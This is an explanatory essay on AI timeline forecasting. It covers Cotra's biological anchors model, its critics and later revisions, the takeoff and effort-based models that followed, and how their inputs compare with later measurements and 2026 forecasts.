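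Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learned. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had learned from text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost every job that depends on language. An AI that could replace workers across the economy, or speed up scientific research tenfold, would have to learn unfamiliar things about as quickly as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning procedure that good by hand, and thought they would more likely have to train a model to learn well. Evolution seems to have produced good learners by selecting among animals over many generations, each lasting months or years. If training a model to learn well needs feedback on a similar timescale, the horizon is long.

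Cotra also saw several ways around this. Trainers can reward a model immediately for steps that usually pay off later, much as adults praise children for doing their homework. They can also break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning and train the model on those. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat strong human players in games of about twenty minutes, although it had trained with a horizon of only about two minutes. Its excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

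A real training run would probably mix tasks of many lengths, and the average horizon could vary widely depending on the mix. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the rest goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks lasting decades. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and more than four years if it is 20%. She had no firm view about which was closer to the truth, and she thought that people's different intuitions about this explained much of their disagreement about timelines.

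### The six anchors

The three horizons give three of the report's six biological anchors, and the other three use different biological quantities. The table below gives Cotra's median estimates of the computation that training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The weights show how likely she thought each anchor was to be the right one. They come mainly from a 2022 summary of her draft by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The last column shows how quickly she expected better algorithms to halve the requirement.

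| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training FLOP, 2020 | Weight | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, with an allowance for worse design | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 15–20% | 3 years |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a long horizon | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2–3 years |
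| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2–3 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15–20% | 2–3 years |
| Evolution | Training has to repeat the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2–3 years |
| None of the six | Every anchor is much too low | — | 10% | — |

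The neural-network anchors together have 65% of the weight, with 30% on the medium horizon and the rest split fairly evenly between the short and long horizons.

The lifetime anchor, the simplest, starts from the computation a brain performs in about a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this to about 10²⁷ to allow for the inferior designs of 2020, and then to 10²⁸ because she doubted the lowest figures. The unadjusted 10²⁴ was only about ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft system. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because machine learning models had always needed much more experience than people to learn the same task. She told Filan that the anchor would require machine learning to start working very differently, with little time for that change to happen.

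The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by every ancestor that had neurons. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. This gives a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly a billion years. The estimate is very high because it assumes that engineers would have to search as wastefully as natural selection did.

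The genome anchor lies between those two. Evolution searched for a compact set of instructions for growing a brain rather than specifying each connection, and the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. If researchers could do the same, they would need far fewer parameters and therefore far less data. Cotra was sceptical, because a model of this kind would perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks perform at most a hundred or so. She also applied the anchor to her video game example. If only a genome's worth of parameters mattered, a model that learned new games as fast as people do would have cost a few million dollars to train in 2020. Nobody had built one, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

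The last 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Cotra's model gives this share no chance of success in any year up to 2100, so its forecast cannot exceed 90% in that period.

### What someone could afford

The second half of the model compares these requirements with the most computation that anyone could buy for one training run. The comparison depends on three trends, and Epoch AI describes Cotra's basis for each.

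Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra relied heavily on *AI and Efficiency*, which found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2018, a halving time of well under two years for the computation required. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI and limited how far each anchor's requirement could fall. For the lifetime anchor, the limit is a factor of about 100 by 2100.

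The model also assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computation halves every two and a half years until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude.

The third trend is spending. Cotra expected budgets to grow very fast until 2025, when the most expensive training run would use $1 billion of computation, and to double every two years after that. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, and assumed that this GDP would grow by 3% a year.

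These inputs determine when training becomes affordable under the short-horizon anchor. The requirement is 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 and halves every three years, so it falls to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the requirement is nearly 8,000 times larger.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
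| 2025 | 3.1 × 10³⁰ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 9.9 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 2036 | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | $45 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

The affordable amount of computation reaches the required amount in the middle of 2035. All the trends are exponential. Falling prices double the affordable amount every two and a half years, rising budgets double it every two years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every three years. Together they halve the gap about 1.23 times a year. Closing an 8,000-fold gap takes almost thirteen halvings, or about ten and a half years.

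Bigger budgets do the most to close the gap, contributing a factor of about 38 between 2025 and the year it closes, compared with 18 from cheaper computation and 11 from better algorithms. The budget in that year is about $38 billion, well below the ceiling of 1% of American GDP, which spending would not reach until the early 2040s.

The same calculation puts the crossing before 2030 for the lifetime anchor and in the 2040s for the medium horizon, whose requirement starts about 3,000 times higher than the short horizon's. The most demanding anchors may never become affordable. If the American economy grows by 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of it will be worth a little over $2 trillion in 2100, enough to buy about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP at the lowest price the model allows. Algorithms would have to improve about 50-fold for this to cover the median long-horizon requirement, and about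 50,000-fold to cover the evolution anchor.

### A probability for each year

A crossing year is based only on the middle of one anchor's range. Cotra treated each requirement as a probability distribution because F, P, H and the other inputs could each take many values. She told Filan that the possible requirements across all the anchors span about 22 orders of magnitude.

For any given year, the model asks how much of each anchor's distribution lies below the affordable amount. It multiplies that share by the anchor's weight and adds up the results:

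**Probability by year t = the sum, over the six anchors, of weight × chance that the requirement in year t is affordable**

In mid-2035, for example, half of the short-horizon distribution falls within the range of affordable training compute. With a weight of 15% to 20%, that anchor adds 7.5 to 10 percentage points to the total probability. The lifetime anchor adds a few more, and the others contribute according to how much of the lower part of their ranges is affordable by then.

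According to Epoch AI, the report's total probability of transformative AI is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It passes 10% in 2031, so it is above 10% by 2036, the probability and date that Karnofsky had chosen in 2016. It passes 50% in 2052, but Cotra gave her median as 2050, a round number, to avoid suggesting too much precision.

These are probabilities that someone could afford to train a transformative model, which Cotra used as a stand-in for when transformative AI would arrive. She told Filan that it might arrive earlier, because several specialised systems might together transform the economy before anyone could train a single model to do it. It might also arrive later, because developers might have the money but lack suitable data or training environments. She thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, since unforeseen obstacles such as regulation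 could cause delays. She thought its probabilities for later decades were too low, because researchers would probably have found approaches that did not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

### Measurements and judgments

Some of the inputs come from data. Biologists have measured the size of the genome and have at least approximate figures for the number of synapses and how often neurons fire. Cotra took the ratio of computation to parameters from existing networks. She could also look up past prices for computation and gains in the efficiency of image recognition. But to forecast from any of these, she had to decide how long a trend would continue, and most of the trends had to continue for decades.

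Cotra used her own judgment to estimate how much less efficient an AI design is than a brain, how long the horizon should be, and how much weight each anchor deserves, because she could not have found these in any dataset. She also used judgment to assign a 10% probability to all the anchors being too low and to set the ceiling on spending, though she could compare the ceiling with historical projects.

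Cotra made another adjustment on economic grounds. If transformative AI had cost only $1 million to train in 2020, she told Filan, someone would almost certainly have trained it already. If it had cost $30 billion, she thought, its absence wasn't evidence about whether that was enough. So she reduced the probability of the cheapest requirements under every anchor, most sharply where those requirements were cheapest.

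When Cotra released the draft in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the graphs by themselves.

Cotra called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of the criticism she had received by 2021 was about them. Some people thought the lifetime anchor would turn out to be right, while others thought anything that used much less computation than evolution would fail. To see how much the choice of weights mattered, she gave all six anchors equal weight, and then tried using only the three neural-network anchors. Neither change moved the median much. When Filan asked, however, she agreed that equal weights gave a quite different chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. She was less confident in the forecast for those early years than in the median, although Open Philanthropy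 was more interested in them.

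## What critics disputed in the biological anchors forecast, and how it has fared

Cotra's weights also troubled David Roodman, the colleague who wrote the study of long-run economic growth. He reviewed her draft in April 2020, several months before she released it. Open Philanthropy did not add his comments to its public folder of reviews until September 2022. An outside review by Jennifer Lin came out that November.

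### Combining anchors that disagree

Roodman pointed out that Cotra's anchors contradict one another. Each gives an estimate of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and the highest median is about ten trillion times the lowest. Cotra took a weighted average of the estimates. Roodman thought this discarded information, because in principle they all measure the same quantity. Given several uncertain measurements of one quantity, a Bayesian statistician multiplies their probability distributions together and rescales the result to add up to 100%.

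A simplified example with two anchors shows how much the choice matters. One puts the requirement at 10³¹ FLOP and the other at 10³⁷, and each has about a two-thirds chance of being right to within a factor of 100. (Both are normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.)

| | Average with equal weights | Bayesian combination |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely requirement | close to 10³¹ or close to 10³⁷ | 10³⁴ |
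| Chance that 10³¹ FLOP is enough | 25% | 2% |
| Chance that the requirement is within a factor of ten of 10³⁴ | 14% | 52% |

The Bayesian answer, 10³⁴, falls in a gap where neither anchor puts much probability, because it is the value that conflicts least with both. Roodman admitted that this looks odd. He wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way of reconciling the anchors, not to apply the formula mechanically. His own attempt was a single framework with two levels of training. At the lower level, a network learns during one training run, much as an animal learns as it matures. At the upper level, researchers try different designs, much as evolution did, and each full training run counts as one step in their search.

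Several readers defended Cotra, arguing that her anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will be like, and that at most one can be true. If a friend is arriving either on the noon train or on the six o'clock flight, nobody should expect him at three. Multiplying would make sense only if each anchor were separate evidence about the same system. This defence of averaging seems right, but other difficulties remain. One reader noted that if any of several approaches would do, transformative AI arrives when the first of them becomes affordable, which is earlier than an average of the dates. Another noted that Cotra had not allowed for engineers searching more efficiently than evolution, so her evolution anchor was closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

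*Concerns with BioAnchors Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the lifetime anchor, at the other end of the range. It notes that training the StarCraft system AlphaStar took about as much computation as a brain performs in four years. The lifetime anchor implied a 22% chance that someone could already train a transformative model, yet nobody had. The post's author therefore put less trust in the early dates and found the evolution anchor, which gives an even chance by 2090, more realistic. Cotra had already assigned less probability to the lowest compute requirements for much the same reason.

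### Whether a brain is any guide to a machine

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky rejected the anchors altogether. He argued that brains and neural networks use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one will need from how much the other uses. He also expected AGI to depend on ideas nobody had had yet. Scott Alexander later compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but engineers could build by 1920. A steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent a change like that. Yudkowsky also thought the forecast was predictably too late, because if the existing approach was going to take until the 2050s, the many people looking for a better one would probably find it first.

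He offered no rival model. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", and said he had given a direction for the error only because people would insist on one. Her caveats did not change his mind, because he thought so much uncertainty was a reason to discard the exercise and start again.

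Karnofsky answered later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He wrote that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report explicitly did not make about how developers would build transformative AI and how closely its arrival would follow the estimates of computation. He read the report as setting rough bounds on the date. He had already written on his blog, Cold Takes, that a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps one inspired by neuroscience, could bring transformative AI much sooner than the model implies. He also contrasted the method with climate models, which he understood as combining a best guess for each factor into a prediction.

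In this defence, Karnofsky accepted that the report would not change the mind of someone who expects AI soon for unrelated reasons. On his reading, it is an argument against the view that transformative AI is centuries away, but it cannot support 2050 against Yudkowsky. Many readers, however, treated 2050 as a best guess, and so did Cotra, who said in 2022 that the model's output had been close to her overall view.

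Alexander's defence in 2022 was weaker. It assumed that natural and artificial designs usually come within a few orders of magnitude of each other in efficiency, and that computation drives progress fairly reliably. Granting both assumptions, he said the report had changed his mind by more than zero.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a more detailed defence in the 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's post. He called forecasting from computation "the worst form of timelines prediction", except for all the others people had tried. He answered the question of why a brain should constrain a machine at all by saying that people had tried the same style of reasoning on a few cases with known answers, and it "kinda sorta works".

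Shah was frank about the weak point. The method assumes that, at any given time, human inventions lag behind their natural counterparts by roughly the same factor in different fields. The evidence for this was an eight-page document comparing a handful of artefacts, and he called the support small and fragile. He listed work that would make him believe it more:

- Someone could fix in advance which measures to compare, and explain why a network's size should match a brain's size when one could match the computation each uses in learning.
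- They could add many more artefacts, and repeat the comparison for the technology of 1950 or 2000 to see whether the lag was as uniform then.
- They could also develop a theory of why two very different processes, evolution and engineering, should show the same gap across unrelated fields.

He did not blame Open Philanthropy for leaving this undone, because few people could do it and he thought they had more useful things to work on.

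Another participant asked whether a slightly crazy argument can change anyone's beliefs. They reasoned that if the best available model is very unlikely to be true, it is only one improbable hypothesis among many and should change the overall estimate very little. Shah agreed with the principle but thought Cotra's framework had a moderate chance of being broadly sound, and that a funder starting with almost no information could reasonably learn a lot from it.

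Yudkowsky's last objection was that the method is too flexible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, confirmed in the discussion that his own work built on Cotra's, and one participant recalled him arguing for ten-year timelines on that basis in 2022. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can yield either 2030 or 2050, its users do not "admit that the intuition comes first". An early reader had praised the same flexibility in the comments under *Draft report on AI timelines*, writing that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can still use the model by entering a much higher requirement and a trend for gathering data.

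Yudkowsky's point counts against using the method to justify a particular date. But people who share a model can at least identify which input they disagree about, and researchers have since measured some of those inputs.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra changed her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* gives the medians of the conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast in her original report as 2090 and 2040, so her best guess had reached the aggressive end of that range within two years.

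Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of AI research, rather than to do any remote job as a virtual worker. If human researchers would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, they would need only one year once they had AI researchers that made the field ten times faster.

The lower bar also changed her view of horizon length, the time a model must act before its trainers can judge it. She had expected long horizons mainly because a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and she had seen little evidence that this was getting easier. But a system that speeds up AI research might not need that ability, because it would mostly write code, which has plenty of training data and quick feedback. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to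 roughly the size of a brain would be enough. A language model's horizon is about one second, while her short-horizon anchor had averaged about 32 seconds.

Her remaining reasons were smaller. Deep learning had kept progressing, and AI systems had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted. If AI products made money, investment in chips and software would probably grow faster than past trends. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting that alone, with her other assumptions unchanged, brings forward the date when training a transformative model becomes affordable by about three years.

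Cotra also saw some evidence for later dates. She was surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models. DeepMind's Chinchilla result had also shown that, to make the best use of computation, developers should train a model of a given size on more data than she had assumed. Several commenters were puzzled that she took this as a reason for later dates, since DeepMind had found a more efficient way to train. Her inference works only if the size of the model is fixed in advance by comparison with the brain. One commenter suggested that brains may be larger than necessary because an animal can get more data only by living longer. If so, a smaller network trained on more data might do as well, and the Chinchilla result would not be a reason for later dates.

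Cotra also acknowledged pressures on her judgment. She thought she might be changing her view too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard criticism that her dates were too late. Almost nobody around her argued that they were too early, although most economists and machine learning researchers would have, and she admitted that she was less interested in their objections than she should have been.

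In what turned out to be a very important comment, a reader of her post asked whether she still expected algorithmic efficiency to double about every two and a half years, when Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had suggested it was now doubling every year. Years later, a reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that none of the reasons in her post was a direct increase in that rate.

### AI that speeds up AI research

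Cotra extended past trends in algorithms, prices and spending as though AI would not affect them until transformative AI arrived. Her colleague Tom Davidson removed that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published in January 2023. An engineer who worked on the report wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that the basic model had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021.

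Davidson's model tracks effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new algorithms achieve the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of paid work, measured by economic value. That work includes research on chips and software, where AI adds to what human researchers do. Chips and algorithms then improve faster, which raises effective compute again.

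The speed of this loop depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to perform each further share of tasks. Davidson estimated this from seven considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size. His central guess was that going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes 100 times more effective compute, and going from 20% to all of them takes a further 10,000 times more. In his model, investors and governments take notice at around 20%, and spending surges.

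At about 2.5-fold growth a year, the rate in his original settings, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. Davidson expected it to take about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. By Alexander's account, the feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

The model does not work out how much firms would invest to make a profit, and it assumes no delay between training a system and using it. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* argued for longer timelines, partly because developers may run short of good data. Its author doubted that AI-generated data would stay faithful to the real world or keep the right mix of cases.

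Shah thinks the missing feedback is the main reason Cotra's dates were too late. Alexander disagrees. He wrote in February 2026 that even 2043 now seemed late and that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, so some other mistake must explain much of the gap.

### The inputs against later measurements

Alexander looked for that mistake in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten. He relied on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which reran Davidson's model with measurements by Epoch AI. The table compares those measurements with Cotra's assumptions, converted into growth per year.

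| Input | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times | about 3 times |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 times after 2025, much faster before | about 2.5 times |
| Computation in the largest training run | 1.9 times after 2025, much faster before | 3.6 to 5 times |

Cotra forecast computation well. She predicted that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Crox, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth of four to five times a year would bring the largest run to between 5 and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years later. Alexander judged her close on spending too, and said she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She left out one smaller factor, that companies would train their largest models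 for longer.

Algorithms improved faster than Cotra forecast. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the computation needed for a given result halves in under eight months, whereas Cotra had assumed two to three and a half years. Alexander put the combined growth in effective compute at 10.7 times a year, against 3.6 in the earlier forecasts. Crox put it at about 12 times a year, against 2.5 in Davidson's original model. The gap is probably smaller in Alexander's comparison because Cotra expected spending to grow rapidly before 2025. Even on Alexander's figures, the error compounds to a factor of about 230 in five years.

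Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input. The image recognition study she mainly relied on implied 1.7-fold progress a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for only about a third of the shortfall, and the rest comes from the study's own estimate. Alexander attributes this to the study's test, matching a 2012 image classifier, which had become an easy task with few improvements left to find. He says algorithms advance faster on harder tasks.

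Epoch's estimate of a tripling is uncertain. Crox notes that Epoch had few data points, had to combine different tests, and could not separate better algorithms from better training data.

Correcting this one number would have made little difference to Cotra's forecast, though Alexander concluded that it would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Cotra also set too low a limit on the total improvement in algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor, the most heavily weighted, she allowed a factor of 1,000, which threefold annual progress uses up by 2026. After that, only cheaper chips and bigger budgets can make the median requirement affordable, which happens in about 2043 or 2044, the same date as with her slower rate. Removing the limit as well moves the date to about 2032.

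Crox, too, changed more than the growth rates. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but Crox found that those numbers alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the effective compute that AGI requires from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². To get the lower figure, he guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's estimates to work out how much more compute full automation would take. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and he settled on about 2030 after allowing for a slowdown in spending and a range of scenarios.

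Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence. Like Cotra, he compares a growing supply of computation with a fixed requirement, but he derives the requirement from what existing AI can do instead of from the brain. As a result, reasonable people can now differ most over an estimate of present-day automation.

Other critics came closer to identifying the forecast's weaknesses. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole forecast rested on the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. The assumption strongly affects the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100, which drops from 78% to 34% if prices fall 144-fold and then stop. Alexander thinks this hardly matters if AGI arrives before prices stop falling. Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms came from one paper about image classifiers.

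Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. He also identified a flaw in the model's structure. Cotra used a probability distribution for the required computation, but a single halving time for prices and another for algorithms. The model therefore left out her uncertainty about those rates, which made its forecast overconfident. If she had used a range of rates that reached a tripling a year, and loosened the limits to match, she would have given early dates more probability even with the same central guesses.

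Consulting more people in 2022 would not necessarily have improved Cotra's forecast, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, would have moved it in the wrong direction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had asked them about several of the model's inputs. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* substituted their answers for Cotra's and obtained about a 3% chance that the required computation would be affordable by 2030 and 20% by 2050, compared with Cotra's 8% and 46%.

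The anchors themselves are harder to judge. Alexander used results from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. He wrote that AI could already do most tasks lasting seconds and was approaching tasks of a day, which ruled out the short-horizon anchor. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) later reported a longer horizon, putting an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

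But METR and Cotra measure different things. Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, and a model can learn from brief feedback and go on to do long tasks. METR's results do not show how much of that happened, so they cannot rule out any of her anchors. It is also not yet clear whether Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors was right. Alexander sees no sign yet of the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come early either because deep learning paid off quickly or because something replaced it, and Alexander thinks the first has turned out to be true.

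### Forecasts in 2026

Alexander says a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible and that current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The views of people who follow AI forecasting most closely fit that range. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gives Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding as 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as the early 2030s. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, though Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

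In October 2022, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a demanding version of AGI was 2040, the same as Cotra's new median for transformative AI. By July 2026, the Metaculus median had moved to October 2032. Its median for a weaker version was 2028 on both dates.

Larger panels remain much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median AGI date of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. It defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

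These groups are forecasting different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. Still, the median forecast of a large panel of experts in 2026 is the same as the one Cotra published in 2020, and her forecast could yet prove closer to the truth than Alexander expects. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post took Yudkowsky's date to be 2028 to 2030, based on a half-serious bet and a remark on Twitter. He calculated that Yudkowsky's forecast would prove closer than Cotra's if AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself arrived before 2037, and he put the chance of that at about 55%.

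## Forecasting AGI from the record of past attempts

Cotra had to guess how AI would work, and her critics disputed most of her guesses. Her colleague Tom Davidson tried to do without such guesses in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people treat as the start of the field of AI. Once a year this person learns how many researchers are working on AI, how much computation they are using, and that nobody has built AGI yet. They hear nothing about what the machines can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by 2036.

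His definition of AGI covered a single program or a group of programs, provided they cost no more than a human doing the same work. He called the result a prior and expected readers to adjust it after looking at more detailed evidence.

### Laplace's rule

Davidson began with a puzzle from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace about how to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. Laplace assumed that the chance is the same every day and that, at the outset, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. His answer is (N + 1) / (N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if the observer had also seen two extra days before the record began, one with a sunrise and one without.

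For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and by 2020 there had been 64 failures. Adding the two imaginary observations gives one success in 66, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

This is too high because the rule starts from an absurd estimate. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which nobody familiar with ambitious research would have accepted. The failures since then have lowered the estimate, but not enough to make up for that start. The early figures also depend on how long a trial is assumed to last. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

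The rule gives even odder results for someone who thinks AGI might be impossible. Suppose they start with a 20% credence that it is impossible and put the other 80% on Laplace's rule. Under the rule, 64 failures in a row were very unlikely, so by 2020 they would be more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible.

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the work, Davidson compared Laplace's reasoning to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. People know that buildings usually last for years and that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

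### A lower starting point

Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success on the first attempt. If f is 1/300, the record in effect opens with 300 imaginary observations, one of them a success. After n real failures there is still only one success, now among 300 + n observations. In general:

**Chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/f + n)**

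Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2. The same cancelling as before gives the chance of at least one success in the next m trials:

**Chance of success within m trials = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)**

With f at 1/300, a start in 1956 and 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points.

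| First-trial probability | Within the first 100 years of research | In 2021, after 64 failures | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1 in 66 | 20% | 55% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 1 in 114 | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 1 in 164 | 9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1 in 364 | 4% | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 1 in 3,064 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

When f is 1/300, the 64 failures lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expected the project to take centuries has little reason to be discouraged by 64 years of failure. Davidson concluded that past failure cannot by itself justify a forecast for 2036 much below 5%. A forecast that low has to rest mostly on a belief that AGI was extremely hard from the start, or on evidence he had set aside.

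The forecaster can also choose how fast to learn from failure. Davidson sets this by holding f fixed and varying the number of "virtual successes", the imaginary successes at the start of the record. If f is 1/100, a century of failure lowers the annual chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with 0.1. He thought that with ten the estimate responded too slowly to failure, and he preferred a value between 0.5 and 1. At his central f, the 2036 figure varies by less than a percentage point across that range.

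### Choosing the first-trial probability

The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on f. Davidson estimated f from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that AGI resembles in some respect.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
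| Technologies that transform work and society | Perhaps two cases, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, of which he expected fewer than one to succeed within a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Data from the research group AI Impacts on how long conjectures stay open | About 1/170 | Least |

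Two transformations in 10,000 years would suggest a chance of about 1/5000 a year. Davidson reached a much higher ceiling by assuming that such events are more likely in years when technology is advancing quickly. He checked his reasoning against other technologies of 2020. If a scientific field's interest in AGI is a reason to expect AGI, the same reasoning applies to whatever else scientists are trying to build, and it should not imply that a great many revolutionary inventions are coming.

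He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and called all the arguments for it "fairly weak". The best data are on mathematical conjectures, which he thought were the least like AGI. The class he trusted most has a worse problem, because it is a list of eleven successes and can't show how often such efforts fail. He tried to correct for this in the cautious estimate, which gives a field a 25% chance of success in its first century, but he had no count of failures to check the correction against.

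### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit for counting trials when the field is growing fast, so Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. He used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much work AGI would take, and he thought each 1% increase would probably bring a similar amount of progress. Under this definition, a field growing at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more.

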